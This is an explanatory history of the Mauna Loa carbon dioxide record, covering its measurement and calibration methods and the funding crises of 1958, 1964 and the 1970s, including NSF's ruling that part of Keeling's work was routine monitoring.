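# How the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record was kept funded, and what it suggests for long-running measurements of AI

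## What is the Mauna Loa record, and who first paid for it?

The Mauna Loa record is a series of measurements of the carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa Observatory, about 3,400 metres up a volcano in Hawaii. It runs from March 1958 to the present with very few breaks. Its graph, the Keeling Curve, is named after Charles David Keeling, the geochemist who began the series and directed it until he died in 2005. His son Ralph Keeling directs it now. Together with air samples from the South Pole, these measurements gave scientists their first unmistakable evidence that carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere as people burned coal, oil and gas.

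Scientists report the result in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in a million molecules of dry air. They use dry air because water vapor lowers the share of carbon dioxide without removing any. *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) gives the example of air with 372 ppm, roughly the level at the start of 2002, which falls to 360.8 ppm when 3% water vapor is added. That drop of about 11 ppm is as large as the real rise over the record's first dozen years, which Keeling (1976) put at 3.4% between 1959 and 1971.

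### Why a volcano in the Pacific

Near the ground, carbon dioxide levels vary widely within a day. Plants take it up in sunlight, plants and soils release it around the clock, and traffic and factories add more. Scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) took measurements on a television tower in a Wisconsin forest. They found a very large daily cycle close to the ground and a much weaker one near the top, 396 metres up, so a reading taken near the ground there mostly reflects the surrounding forest.

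Mauna Loa Observatory is surrounded by miles of bare lava, with ocean beyond. The air that reaches it has usually mixed for days without gaining or losing much carbon dioxide, so the level changes slowly and represents a very large region. But on most days the sun warms the slope and draws up air from the vegetation below, and at night the wind sometimes carries gas from volcanic vents. NOAA's scientists therefore exclude the hours from 11 in the morning to 7 in the evening, any hour in which the readings scatter by more than 0.30 ppm, and most hours that differ from the one before by more than 0.25 ppm. In 2014, 3,323 of 8,760 hours (38%) passed every test. The others stay in the data file with a letter that gives the reason, so that anyone can filter them differently.

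*The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record*, an account of the program by Ralph Keeling and the geochemist Eric Sundquist, reports that after this selection, the yearly average at Mauna Loa is a very good approximation of the average for the whole atmosphere. It is still only an approximation, and NOAA calculates a global mean from remote sites at sea level, leaving out high ones such as Mauna Loa.

### From a stream of air to a number

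The working instrument for most of the record's history was a continuous analyzer, which measures carbon dioxide in a moving stream of air by how much infrared light the air absorbs. NOAA used one until April 2019, when it changed to a laser instrument. Tans and Thoning, who worked on NOAA's measurements, describe the procedure, which follows the strategy that Keeling introduced:

1. A pump draws air from the top of a 38-metre tower and passes it through a cold trap, where the water vapor freezes onto the walls. (In the early years there was no tower, and Keeling's air lines ended at four points of the compass around the station.)
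2. The dry air flows through a small cell with a window at each end. Infrared light enters at one window, the carbon dioxide absorbs part of it, and a detector behind the other window turns the remaining light into a voltage.
3. That voltage also depends on the pressure and temperature in the cell, so by itself it gives no concentration. Once an hour the system shuts off the outside air and sends through three reference gases, bottled mixtures with known amounts of carbon dioxide, for five minutes each. In one example they held 370.50, 379.93 and 389.72 ppm. Only the last two minutes of each count, because the previous gas needs time to clear.
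4. Three known concentrations and three voltages fix a curve, a quadratic function. The scientists read the concentration of the outside air off that curve.
5. Every 25 hours the system also measures a "target gas", a bottle whose content the staff know but which the system treats as unknown. A wrong answer points to a fault in the reference gases. The odd interval moves the test one hour later each day, so that in time it covers every hour.

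Everything then rests on knowing what the reference bottles hold, and for that somebody has to measure a gas without comparing it to another gas. Keeling did this with a manometer, a device for measuring gas pressure, which he adapted from a design in a paper of 1916. NOAA's present version works on the same principle. Technicians fill a vessel of about 6 litres with air from the bottle and measure its pressure and temperature. Since they know the volume, they can calculate the amount of gas:

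*n* = *PV* / *ZRT*

Here *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *T* the temperature, *R* the universal gas constant and *Z* a small correction for the way real gases compress. Next they pass all the air slowly over a trap that liquid nitrogen keeps cold enough to freeze out the carbon dioxide. They remove the remaining traces of water, let the carbon dioxide expand into a vessel of about 10 cubic centimetres, and measure the pressure and temperature again. The trap also catches a little nitrous oxide, which they measure separately and subtract. The concentration is the amount of carbon dioxide divided by the amount of air.

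The small vessel makes a trace gas easy to measure. At 372 ppm, carbon dioxide contributes 372 millionths of the pressure in the large vessel. In a vessel 600 times smaller, at the same temperature, the same carbon dioxide exerts about 22% of the original air pressure.

Keeling's manometer took more than an hour for each sample, far too long for a continuous record, so he used it to calibrate reference gases and used the analyzer to compare those gases with the air. Several ranks of bottled reference gas linked the manometer to the analyzer on the mountain. Sundquist and Keeling report that Scripps staff compared each working bottle with a longer-lasting one, 30 times before the working bottle went into the field and 30 times after it came back. They also report that some of the longer-lasting bottles were compared at least 150 times with gases that the manometer had measured directly.

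Before the first field measurements, Keeling assigned "index" values to two bottles of gas and measured other gases against them. Bacastow (1983) describes these values as close to the true concentrations but arbitrarily fixed. The first manometer calibrations of the reference gases followed in 1959 and 1961, according to Guenther (1981). The earliest readings were therefore on a provisional scale, but Keeling could correct them later because he knew which bottles they were based on. He had to do so more than once, and one correction in the 1970s raised the entire series by a few ppm.

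NOAA's own measurements at the observatory provide a good check on the whole measurement process. NOAA has made them since 1974, with different analyzers, a separate calibration and its own rules for choosing which hours of data to use. In *How CO2 is Measured*, a revised version of their earlier account, Tans and Thoning (2008) compare the two programs' monthly averages from 1974 to 2019 and find a mean difference of 0.07 ppm.

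### The institutions

The Scripps Institution of Oceanography, a research institute of the University of California in San Diego, hired Keeling in 1956, and its Scripps CO2 program produces the record. The US Weather Bureau, the government's forecasting service, ran the observatory in the 1950s, and its successor, NOAA, runs it today. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research, mostly through peer-reviewed grants lasting a few years. The Department of Energy (DOE), created in the late 1970s, studies energy and its side effects, which is why it took up carbon dioxide.

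In the 1950s no agency was responsible for monitoring carbon dioxide in the air, so anyone who wanted to measure it had to get funding from a sponsor with other goals.

### Smog, isotopes and a geophysical year

Keeling began at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) as a young researcher with a new doctorate. *Money for Keeling* (2024), Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), traces Keeling's first funding to concern about smog. In 1954 his research director, Samuel Epstein, asked the Southern California Air Pollution Foundation for money to survey carbon dioxide around California. Car and oil companies had set up the foundation a year earlier to study the haze over Los Angeles. Epstein mentioned that burning fossil fuels seemed to be adding carbon dioxide to the air, and that this might one day matter for climate, but Weart doubts that the remark affected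 the foundation's decision.

A contract with the Atomic Energy Commission provided further support. Harrison Brown, a senior geochemist at Caltech, helped Keeling get it. The commission ran the country's nuclear program and wanted to know about isotopes in the atmosphere, partly because its bomb tests put them there. Keeling's samples could provide some information about carbon isotopes.

With this money Keeling camped around the western United States and filled glass flasks with air, by day and by night. He found a pattern that earlier chemists had missed. At night the carbon dioxide level varied with the local plants and soils, but on sunny afternoons it returned to nearly the same value in forests, on beaches and on bare mountains. In 1978 Keeling put that value at about 315 ppm; later accounts from Scripps give 310. If the atmosphere had a steady background level, careful measurements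 might show it changing.

Published data suggested instead that carbon dioxide levels varied widely from place to place. Chemists had reported values from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator. A new network of 15 stations in Scandinavia was producing similar scatter, with new results published every three months. Most of the scientists who planned new measurements reasonably concluded that if the gas varied by tens of ppm, an instrument accurate to 1 ppm would be a waste of money, and traditional chemical analysis at many stations would do.

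Keeling suspected that the scatter came from the methods and the sites, though by his own account in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*, he had "no more than a few hints" to go on. The best hint was a set of samples from 3,500 metres up in the White Mountains of California, where the carbon dioxide level had barely changed in five days.

Harry Wexler, the Weather Bureau's director of research, saw that record early in 1956 and invited Keeling to Washington. The meeting began at eight in the morning and lasted 15 minutes. Wexler's assistant had coached Keeling on how to use the time. Keeling proposed a continuous analyzer for Mauna Loa, where the bureau was about to replace a small hut with a building in which people could live; Wexler asked many questions, above all about cost, and decided to seek the money. (Sundquist and Ralph Keeling credit Wexler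 with the suggestion to measure on the mountain. The two men may each have had the idea.)

Buying the analyzer was risky. It was expensive, and so was the other equipment needed to run it at a remote station. Its maker, the Applied Physics Corporation, had designed it for industrial plants and did not claim that it was accurate enough for background air. The company could not lend one for a trial, and the engineer who answered Keeling's questions was not convinced that the method would work. There were no reference gases for it. Wexler reasoned that if the White Mountains samples were typical of clean air, high accuracy on Mauna Loa might be worthwhile. Five days of data from one mountain is weak support for that, and I doubt he would have won the argument in an ordinary budget year.

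Governments were then preparing the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a joint program of research on the Earth from July 1957 to December 1958, which they paid for out of a mixture of scientific idealism and Cold War interest. Carbon dioxide ranked low among its subjects, but the program had enough money to spend a little on it. Keeling bought four analyzers with IGY funds from the Weather Bureau, according to the Scripps CO2 Program's *The Early Keeling Curve*. Much of the rest of his first budget went into the calibration laboratory at Scripps.

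### Two snapshots or a continuous series

Roger Revelle, the Scripps director who had brought Keeling there, had a different plan. He wanted to know how much of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels the oceans would absorb. He proposed to survey the air and the sea at many places during the IGY to get a reliable "baseline". Scientists could repeat the survey 10 or 20 years later, when the rise in carbon dioxide would be large enough to stand out against local variation.

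Taking two snapshots years apart was a sensible design for a gas as erratic as the published data suggested. It was also easy to finance, since it needed no money in the years between. A continuous series needs technicians, reference gases and spare parts every year, and the IGY funding had a fixed end.

Revelle came to accept the analyzers, but he wanted to use them on air that ships and aircraft would bring back in flasks. When the equipment for Mauna Loa was ready, he insisted that Keeling start the aircraft and ship sampling first, and he did not sign Keeling's travel orders for Hawaii. Wexler grew anxious as the IGY ran on and eventually sent Ben Harlin, a meteorologist who had operated an analyzer in Antarctica. Harlin and Jack Pales, the observatory's first director, installed the instrument in March 1958. On the first day it measured 313 ppm, within 1 ppm of what Keeling had told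 Harlin to expect.

Keeling later called the agreement an accident. In April the level rose by about 1 ppm, and in May it was higher still. Then power failures stopped the analyzer for several weeks. When it started again in July, the level had fallen below the March value, and it fell further in August before the power failed again. Keeling began to fear that the readings would be hopelessly erratic, much as the skeptics had predicted.

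### November 1958

By November 1958, so little of the International Geophysical Year (IGY) budget remained that the carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa would have to stop. The series was eight months old, had gaps, and did not yet cover a full cycle of the seasons.

Hans Suess, a colleague at Scripps who studied radioactive carbon, had IGY money of his own. On 14 November he wrote to Revelle that the program should continue "under all circumstances" and asked him to transfer about $10,000 of that money to Keeling. To keep his own laboratory going, Suess turned to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was always willing to pay for work on radioactive isotopes.

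AIP's history describes the transfer as typical of its time. Agencies then let scientists spend grants largely as they chose, and geophysics had enough money that a senior researcher could give some away and replace it from other sources. The rescue required a letter between colleagues but no new review. It also depended on Suess, who had published with Revelle on this question in 1957 and understood what the measurements might resolve.

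Keeling and the Scripps chemist Norris Rakestraw had already applied in June 1958 to NSF, whose budget was growing quickly after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. NSF agreed to pay, and its grants became the program's steadiest support, though each lasted two to three years and then required a new proposal.

Cash was only part of the program's support. In *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, Keeling (1960) thanks NSF, the Weather Bureau and the Navy's research office for funds, and also lists much help with staff, transport and sampling. Weather Bureau employees ran the analyzer at Mauna Loa and took samples at the South Pole and on Arctic ice floes. An Air Force weather squadron collected air from its aircraft over the Pacific. The bureau also stationed some staff at Scripps until August 1963. Such help rarely appears in a tally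 of grants, and a program can lose it when another agency's budget is cut, as the Scripps program did shortly before its measurements stopped in 1964.

### The findings of 1960

After November 1958 the carbon dioxide level at Mauna Loa rose to a peak in May, then fell until autumn, almost exactly as it had the year before. The drift that had worried Keeling was a seasonal cycle. In his 1960 paper he reported the cycle at every northern site, and at sites nearer the Arctic the swing was larger and the low point came earlier. He found no such cycle in the southern hemisphere.

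Keeling attributed the cycle to land plants, which take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow in summer and return it as they decay. The timing of the cycle fitted this explanation, as did the smaller area of vegetation in the south. Plant carbon also contains slightly less of the heavy isotope carbon-13 than carbon in the air does, and the carbon that came and went with the seasons had the same deficit, about 22 parts per thousand relative to the standard. He called the conclusion tentative because he had few isotope measurements.

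Keeling also found that carbon dioxide was rising. Wherever the data covered more than a year, the second year's average was higher than the first. At the South Pole, where he had the longest series, the increase was about 1.3 ppm a year; over the northern Pacific it was between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm. Nobody had expected to see this during the IGY. The seasonal swing in the north is several times larger than one year's rise, so comparing a survey in May with one in October could have hidden several years' increase or falsely suggested one. Because Keeling had measured the seasonal cycle, he could compare each month with the same month a year earlier, and two years of data were enough for a rough estimate of the rise.

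The early South Pole data were not enough for a good estimate of the yearly rise in carbon dioxide. Fossil fuels would have added about 1.4 ppm a year if all of their carbon dioxide had stayed in the air, and the rise measured at the South Pole was so close to this that it suggested the oceans absorbed almost nothing. Keeling noted this but warned that a small shift in the seasonal processes could produce the same result. By early 1962, with four years of data from Mauna Loa, he could show that only about half of the fossil carbon dioxide was accumulating in the air. Revelle and Suess had predicted in 1957 that the oceans would take up much of it, but the older chemical data had seemed to prove them wrong.

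## Why did the measurements stop in 1964?

The analyzer on Mauna Loa stopped in early 1964, after the Weather Bureau withdrew most of the people who looked after it. NSF grants paid for Keeling's research, but the bureau ran the observatory, employed its staff and provided him with help at Scripps. A cut in the bureau's budget therefore affected his program even while he had an NSF grant.

### The cuts

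Congress ordered cuts in federal spending for 1964, including at the science agencies. The Weather Bureau responded by dropping research that had no direct bearing on forecasting. The government's 1964 financial year began on 1 July 1963, so a cut for 1964 could take effect that summer. That probably explains why some accounts put the crisis in 1963 and others in 1964.

Measuring carbon dioxide did not help the bureau forecast the next day's weather, and Harry Wexler, the official who had defended the measurements anyway, died in 1962. In Weart's *Interview of Donald Pack* (1991), Pack, who worked in the bureau's Air Resources Laboratory, says that Wexler had insisted that the measurements continue and that Lester Machta, who led the laboratory, took up the cause after him. Pack could not remember anyone outside the laboratory, apart from Wexler, who had helped.

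Most of the details of the next few months come from Keeling's 1998 autobiography, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth*. In August 1963 the bureau reassigned the assistant it had stationed with him at Scripps. The staff at Mauna Loa fell from eight to three. At one point, according to AIP's history, officials told the staff that the station would probably close.

Machta used the carbon dioxide work as an argument for keeping it open. Pack remembered the observatory's other work as mostly ordinary weather observation, along with some good measurements of sunlight. Carbon dioxide gave Machta a reason to keep this particular mountain, since few other places had air so free of local contamination. His laboratory also had a direct interest. Pack recalled that it took over the scientific budget at Mauna Loa in the early 1960s, while the bureau's regional office still looked after such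 things as the road. (Machta later wanted the government to run the measurements itself, which set him against Keeling.)

The observatory survived, though it is hard to tell how much Machta's argument helped. Pack remembered little about the crisis, because the laboratory was busy at the time finding scientists for the Public Health Service. He recalled that the laboratory twice supported Keeling unofficially when nobody could find funds for him, but he gave no dates, so it is unclear whether either occasion was in 1963.

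### What Keeling gave up

AIP estimates that the carbon dioxide program needed roughly $100,000 a year. That was about ten times what Hans Suess had transferred to rescue it in November 1958, and too much for one colleague to spare easily from his own grant.

Keeling gave up sampling from ships and aircraft. Those samples had shown how carbon dioxide varied with latitude, which a single station cannot show. He and the meteorologist Bert Bolin had analyzed this variation in a 1963 paper.

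At the end of 1963 Keeling also lost the continuous analyzer at the South Pole. It was expensive and time-consuming, though he wrote in 1978 only that problems of cost "contributed" to the decision. From then on the Scripps series at the Pole depended on air collected in flasks. A flask sample records one moment, whereas an analyzer draws a continuous trace on a paper chart, in which a sudden spike can reveal a local source. Such spikes had pointed to the station's own machinery at the South Pole and to volcanic vents at Mauna Loa. Someone with only a flask sample must judge from the weather, or from a second flask, whether the air was clean.

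Keeling had also run an analyzer on the pier at Scripps, mainly to test the equipment, but that series ended in 1962. When the Mauna Loa analyzer stopped a few weeks after the one at the South Pole, the program had no continuous field measurements left.

### The gap and the restart

Keeling went to Washington to plead for the program. By his account, the visit had no tangible effect until the measurements had stopped. NSF then agreed to pay for a technician, John Chin, and the analyzer was running again in May 1964.

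The monthly data show a three-month gap in 1964. Keeling and Whorf (2001), in *Atmospheric CO2 concentrations (ppmv) derived from in situ air samples*, enter −99.99 for any month without a usable average. In 1964 the Scripps series lacks averages for February, March and April. In 1958, the year of the power failures, it lacks June and October after measurements began in March. The analyzer could have stopped during January 1964 and restarted during May, so the outage may have lasted a few weeks longer than three months. The missing months in 1964 fell in the part of the year when carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa climbs towards its May peak.

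According to a NOAA caption, Chin tended the analyzer for four decades, from 1963 to 2004, starting a year earlier than Keeling's account suggests. He may already have been on the observatory's staff when NSF began to pay for his work on carbon dioxide, which would reconcile the dates, but the caption is not enough to confirm this. Keeling evidently thought of him as more than a caretaker, because Chin is a co-author of the group's 1976 paper on the Mauna Loa data.

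NSF could step in because it was a separate agency with its own budget and its own reasons for supporting the work. Ralph Keeling made this point in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (2025), where he called the NSF of 1963 a "safety net". But Congress was cutting science budgets generally, so NSF's help was limited to saving one analyzer, and the South Pole was left without one.

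### Did the instrument fail, or did the staff turn it off?

The published accounts agree on the budget cuts but differ on what happened to the analyzer. According to AIP's history, the delicate instrument broke down in the spring of 1964 despite long hours of work by the staff, and Keeling used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician. Weart credits this information about the breakdown to Forrest Mims, who has written about the observatory. Keeling wrote in his autobiography that the few remaining staff shut the analyzer off at the first sign of trouble.

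Both versions include an equipment fault, and they differ mainly over how hard anyone tried to repair it. Keeling was in California, so he did not see what the staff did, and he had an interest in blaming the cuts. Weart got Mims's information second hand. Still, three pieces of evidence favor Keeling's emphasis on staffing.

- His earlier account, from 1978, already attributes the gap to disruptions under the threat of closure and does not mention a breakdown.
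- The blank months begin in February, which fits his phrase "the early part of 1964" better than a breakdown in spring.
- The instrument recovered. The same analyzer, with its radio tubes and its original chart recorder, collected data until January 2006, according to NOAA.

The machine ran for another 42 years, so someone with the time and skill could have fixed whatever went wrong in 1964. The American Institute of Physics (2009) published a graph of the record with much the same conclusion in its caption: better funding could have avoided the problems behind the gap. Most likely, an ordinary fault occurred when the observatory no longer had enough people to deal with it.

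Hawaiʻi Public Radio correctly reports that Keeling appealed to NSF and saved his program, but it omits the three months of missing measurements. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* first says that the program has continued "without interruption" since the late 1950s. It later says, correctly, that the program shut down for a period in 1964 and would have ended then if Keeling had not pushed hard to keep it going.

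### Did NSF withdraw its support?

A widely copied biography of Keeling gives a different account, in which NSF stopped supporting him in the early 1960s because it considered the results "routine". If that were right, NSF would have endangered the record that it later rescued.

Keeling's accounts do not support this. The Weather Bureau's budget failed in 1963, and NSF paid for the restart. He dates NSF's complaints about "routine monitoring" to the 1970s, as does AIP's history, which draws on his office files as well as his autobiography. His group's 1976 paper acknowledges a series of six NSF grants and thanks NOAA and its predecessors for facilities, transport and staff. That division of support is consistent with the measurements stopping because the Weather Bureau no longer provided staff, even though NSF's grants continued.

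The biography may have dated a real dispute about ten years too early. *Charles David Keeling Papers*, the UC San Diego library's guide to his archive, could add to the confusion. It says the program was extended after the geophysical year "with funding support from the NSF, which continued uninterrupted until budget cuts in 1964", and then resumed through Keeling's efforts. The "which" can equally refer to the program or to NSF's funding. The other evidence indicates that the program continued until the cuts, though a quick reader would take the sentence to mean that NSF's money ran out. Under either reading, NSF had not dropped Keeling in the early 1960s, and the guide doesn't mention routine work in connection with 1964.

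### Warnings and actual losses

Keeling concluded from the episode that long environmental series have "no particular priority in the funding world", even though their main value is their continuity. His account also suggests that funders ignored a warning and responded only after a loss.

The stoppage may have made Keeling's request for funding more persuasive. Program leaders predict damage whenever they face a cut, and an official in Washington cannot easily tell which predictions are right. Once the analyzer had stopped, nobody could dispute that the cuts had damaged the record. The stoppage also made the request smaller and clearer, because Keeling could now ask for one technician to run one machine instead of defending a whole program in general terms.

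But the order of events does not prove that the stoppage caused NSF to act. Agencies take time to decide, and Keeling's visit to Washington may have started a process that happened to finish after the analyzer stopped. Keeling is also the main witness, and he published his account 34 years later.

Other events in the same program give mixed evidence on whether help came after a warning or only after a loss. In November 1958 a warning was enough, and Suess provided money before the measurements ended. But Suess was giving his own funds, whereas in 1963 Keeling was appealing to agencies that Congress had told to spend less. The observatory also stayed open after it was threatened with closure. The program lost the South Pole analyzer only weeks before the one at Mauna Loa, and that loss did not prompt a rescue.

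The South Pole is the most useful comparison, because Keeling lost an analyzer there and another at Mauna Loa in the same winter, and got only the Mauna Loa one back. Mauna Loa was much cheaper to restart. The building was still open, and the instrument needed only repair and regular attention, which one salary would cover. Restarting in Antarctica would have meant paying again for the costly operation Keeling had just given up. Funders may therefore pay to reverse a loss mainly when it is visible and cheap to reverse. Two analyzers are too few to establish that, and Keeling may have just argued harder for the one in Hawaii.

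By then, NSF also stood to lose a valuable record. Mauna Loa had produced nearly six years of data, which had revealed the seasonal cycle and established how much of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air. Keeling thought the timing was fortunate. He wrote that if the two remote stations had not proved their worth before 1964, the cost would probably have discouraged anyone from starting such work for at least several more years.

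Keeling considered whether the Scandinavian network would have filled the gap. Walter Bischof, who took over the Swedish measurements in 1959, soon grew suspicious of the scatter because samples from aircraft disagreed with those from the ground. He adopted an infrared analyzer, and Keeling expected much better data would have followed within a year or two. But the Scandinavians had no money for continuous measurements at a remote station, and Keeling thought that without such a station, data as good as Mauna Loa's might have taken many years to appear.

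The program remained insecure after the restart. In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee called for carbon dioxide measurements "for at least the next several decades", funded through the Weather Bureau and its collaborators. According to AIP's history, this endorsement brought only minimal funding for a few years, and by 1970 severe cuts threatened the program again.

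## Why did the National Science Foundation call the work routine?

The 1965 panel wanted decades of measurements but did not decide who should make them. Over the next ten years, officials at two agencies tried to move the job away from Keeling. Government weather scientists offered to take it over. NSF officials told him that their agency paid for research and that much of his work no longer qualified.

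### What the panel wanted

Revelle led the five scientists who wrote the chapter on carbon dioxide in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). The other four were the geochemists Wallace Broecker and Harmon Craig, Joseph Smagorinsky of the Weather Bureau, and Keeling, who therefore helped recommend his own work.

The panel expected carbon dioxide in the air to rise by close to 25% by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate measurably. It could not yet point to any warming from the increase. The world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, although more than 40% of the increase from fossil fuels had come in those years, and the panel concluded that other processes were at least partly hiding the effect. The Weather Bureau was building computer models that might give useful predictions within two or three years. The panel wanted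 precise carbon dioxide measurements to check those predictions, and so presented the series as a test of a hypothesis, though a very slow one.

The chapter also gives an example of research that the record had already made possible. Fossil fuel is so old that its radioactive carbon-14 has decayed, so burning it dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. Tree rings suggested a dilution of 1% to 2% between 1850 and 1950. The panel used that dilution, the share of fossil carbon dioxide that the record had shown to stay in the air, and a range of guesses about the carbon in plants and soils to estimate how thick a layer of sea water was exchanging carbon dioxide with the atmosphere. A dilution of 2%, which the panel thought most probable, implied a layer 100 to 240 metres thick, while a dilution of 1% implied 440 to 560 metres. These figures were consistent with the few hundred metres that oceanographers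 thought plausible for mixing over several decades.

The panel's recommendation named neither the Weather Bureau's "collaborators" nor a sum of money.

### Machta's letters

Lester Machta, who had used the carbon dioxide work to defend the observatory in 1963, was already looking for ways to make it depend less on Charles Keeling. Eric Sundquist and Ralph Keeling found Machta's letters in the Scripps files. Charles Keeling had left the episode out of his autobiography.

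On 30 April 1965, before the panel reported, Machta asked Keeling what he thought of having the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, supply the reference gases. Machta worried about a "possible lack of continuity should you change your interest" or become unable to keep supplying the bottles. He also thought that as more organizations asked for reference gases, the work would take time from Keeling's research.

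The panel's report came out in November. On 23 December Machta invited Walter Bischof, the Swedish carbon dioxide specialist, to spend a year or more in the United States and help start a larger worldwide monitoring program. He told Bischof that a committee of the government's highest scientific body had "specifically charged" the Environmental Science Services Administration (ESSA), the new parent agency of the Weather Bureau, with continuing the measurements. This overstated the advisory panel's authority, and Machta left out what the panel had said about collaborators. He also offered Bischof the help of a bureau employee who had worked in Keeling's laboratory.

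Keeling went along with the plan, but told Machta that he was worried about the quality of the data. Machta replied on 10 March 1966 that he hoped ESSA scientists would relieve Keeling of "any need to study the secular changes", meaning the long-term rise, so that creative scientists such as Keeling could work full-time on other parts of the carbon dioxide cycle.

Sundquist and Ralph Keeling read the letters as an early attempt to replace a university program with a federal one, and point out that neither ESSA nor the National Bureau of Standards had yet shown that it could measure atmospheric carbon dioxide on its own. They are not neutral, since one of them runs the Scripps program. But the letters support their main point, because Machta was proposing to take away the measurement that the panel had just praised, and he described this to Keeling as a favor, perhaps sincerely.

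### Half of it routine

In 1971, after the cuts of 1970, NSF gave Keeling a generous grant. A few months later, according to Keeling's *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (1998), the agency asked him what fraction of his work was routine.

NSF asked Keeling to separate his "basic research" from his "routine monitoring" so that it could pass the monitoring to another agency. AIP writes that he did not reply. In his own account, he declared that none of the work was routine. The two accounts may describe different moments in a long correspondence, but in both he refused to make the distinction. NSF then ruled that half of the program was routine.

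The program would have been difficult to divide in half. The record depended on both the analyzer on Mauna Loa and the laboratory in California, whose calibrations were needed to get usable concentrations from the analyzer. NSF could have split the cost, but another agency would then have had to pay the other half on time every year for work it did not control.

NSF was still discussing its position two years later, on 17 May 1973, when it wrote to Christian Junge, a leading German atmospheric chemist. Keeling was also arguing his side in letters. In one about calibration and data processing, written in March 1973, he said these tasks were "by no stretch of the imagination routine, but they are extremely tedious". He feared that nobody would ever solve them all properly, because they bored people.

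Some officials' dislike of Keeling might partly explain this. They found him a demanding know-it-all who always wanted more money for more precision, and AIP reports that some would have preferred to measure carbon dioxide without him. Even Revelle, his friend and former director, called him "a peculiar guy".

But NSF treated at least one other scientist more harshly. Keeling reports that Robert Charlson, who measured aerosols, the fine airborne particles that scatter sunlight, lost all his NSF support under the same doctrine. That counts against the idea that officials invented the distinction to get rid of one difficult grantee. By 1971 Keeling had 13 years of data, a presidential panel's endorsement and an easily read curve. Aerosols stay in the air for only days or weeks, so measurements from one mountain can't represent the whole atmosphere, and an aerosol record takes longer to show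 a simple pattern. If that explains the difference in treatment, NSF's doctrine was harshest on the record that had had the least time to prove its value. However, Keeling is the source for Charlson's case, and NSF may have had other objections to the aerosol work.

The federal government had also changed how it funded science. According to AIP's history, the informal trust that let Hans Suess rescue the program in 1958 gave way during the 1960s to formal review by larger agencies with tighter rules. Officials now had to fit each program into a category, and Keeling's fitted badly because it was too repetitive for an agency that looked for new ideas and too experimental for one that issued weather forecasts.

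### A budget for accidents

Meanwhile, another agency was getting money for just this kind of work. The environmental movement had made pollution a federal responsibility, and officials created a budget heading called "Global Monitoring of Climatic Change". AIP reports that funding under this heading had been flat for years, then doubled twice between 1971 and 1975.

In 1973, when funding cuts again threatened Mauna Loa Observatory, Machta's organization, by then NOAA's Air Resources Laboratories, took over running and maintaining it. The laboratories' monitoring group grew out of one that the Weather Bureau set up in 1948 to help the Atomic Energy Commission track fallout from bomb tests. That earlier group later took on work on smog as well.

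The money came from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification". The word "inadvertent" set this subject apart from deliberate modification, such as seeding clouds to make rain, which also interested the government. Burning coal changed the weather by accident, so carbon dioxide research could go under the same general subject. AIP's history says it ended up there for lack of a better place.

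Scientists had helped to bring this about. *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy*, Hart's study of the years 1957 to 1974, describes how climate researchers tried to win allies by taking sides in disputes between agencies over weather modification, and tried to interest other agencies by borrowing the language of the environmental movement. Hart judges that none of their strategies worked particularly well. The growth of the monitoring budget still looks like a success, though the environmental movement might have produced it without the researchers' help.

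The takeover kept the building open, which NSF grants to Scripps could not have done, but it also put Keeling's analyzer in a station run by people who meant to measure carbon dioxide themselves and began doing so in 1974. NSF kept giving him grants for particular projects, so its ruling that the work was routine did not end his program in these years. The ruling did, however, supply an argument for later plans to merge his work into NOAA's.

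### The agencies' case

NSF's position was more reasonable than it looks now that the Keeling Curve is famous. Congress had set the agency up to pay for basic research, and every grant it renewed left less money for new ideas. A series with no end date was hard to fit into such a budget. Suppose an agency takes on one new series each year, each costing $100,000 a year, roughly what the carbon dioxide program had needed in the early 1960s, and never stops any of them. After 20 years, it is committed to spending $2 million a year on existing series before it funds any new proposals. Keeling's program was cheap, but an official who accepted his argument would have had to accept it from every other scientist with a good instrument and a long record.

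The timing also favored a transfer to NOAA, which, unlike NSF, had a growing budget for monitoring and a duty to watch the atmosphere. If NSF kept paying, it would be spending research money on work that Congress was now funding elsewhere.

Machta's worry about continuity was sound too. The government was being asked to support measurements for several decades, and their accuracy depended largely on the methods and reference gases of one man, Charles David Keeling. He could fall ill, take up another subject or move to a university that did not want the laboratory. Sundquist and Keeling almost concede this when they write that the record would not have been possible without Charles David Keeling's "singular talents and persistence". He stayed for 47 years and his son succeeded him, but no agency could have planned on that in 1965.

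The program's own history contradicts parts of this case, though. NSF assumed that routine work would be safe with an agency whose mission it suited, but the Weather Bureau's cuts had stopped the record in 1964, and NSF had rescued it. Things were better in 1973 because carbon dioxide now had a place in a named budget, but NOAA's money for monitoring leveled off after 1975. Scripps Institution of Oceanography argues that a university program is no more exposed to policy changes than a government one, and may be less so, because it can apply to several sponsors. Keeling did this in the 1970s, getting some money from the new United Nations Environment Programme. Judging by events up to 1975, neither a government agency nor a university was safe by itself.

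Another problem with the argument about open-ended spending is that NSF already had a way to limit it. Keeling's grants lasted two or three years, and each time he applied, other scientists read his proposal and could have advised NSF to stop. Scripps reports that favorable reviews were easier to get than steady money from agencies whose priorities and doctrines kept changing. If so, NSF could have relied on its reviewers to identify a series that had stopped producing anything, without ruling that the work was routine.

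One reviewer who grudgingly backed a proposal in 1979 compared monitoring to motherhood and added that it seemed to be more expensive. In *Earth monitoring*, Nisbet (2007), an atmospheric scientist outside the Scripps program, blames many of Keeling's difficulties on scientists' own attitudes. He argues that monitoring papers are hard to publish and few people read them, and that even Keeling's 1960 paper gathered citations slowly. Officials who thought the work dull were probably repeating what they heard from the researchers they served.

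### Where does the research stop?

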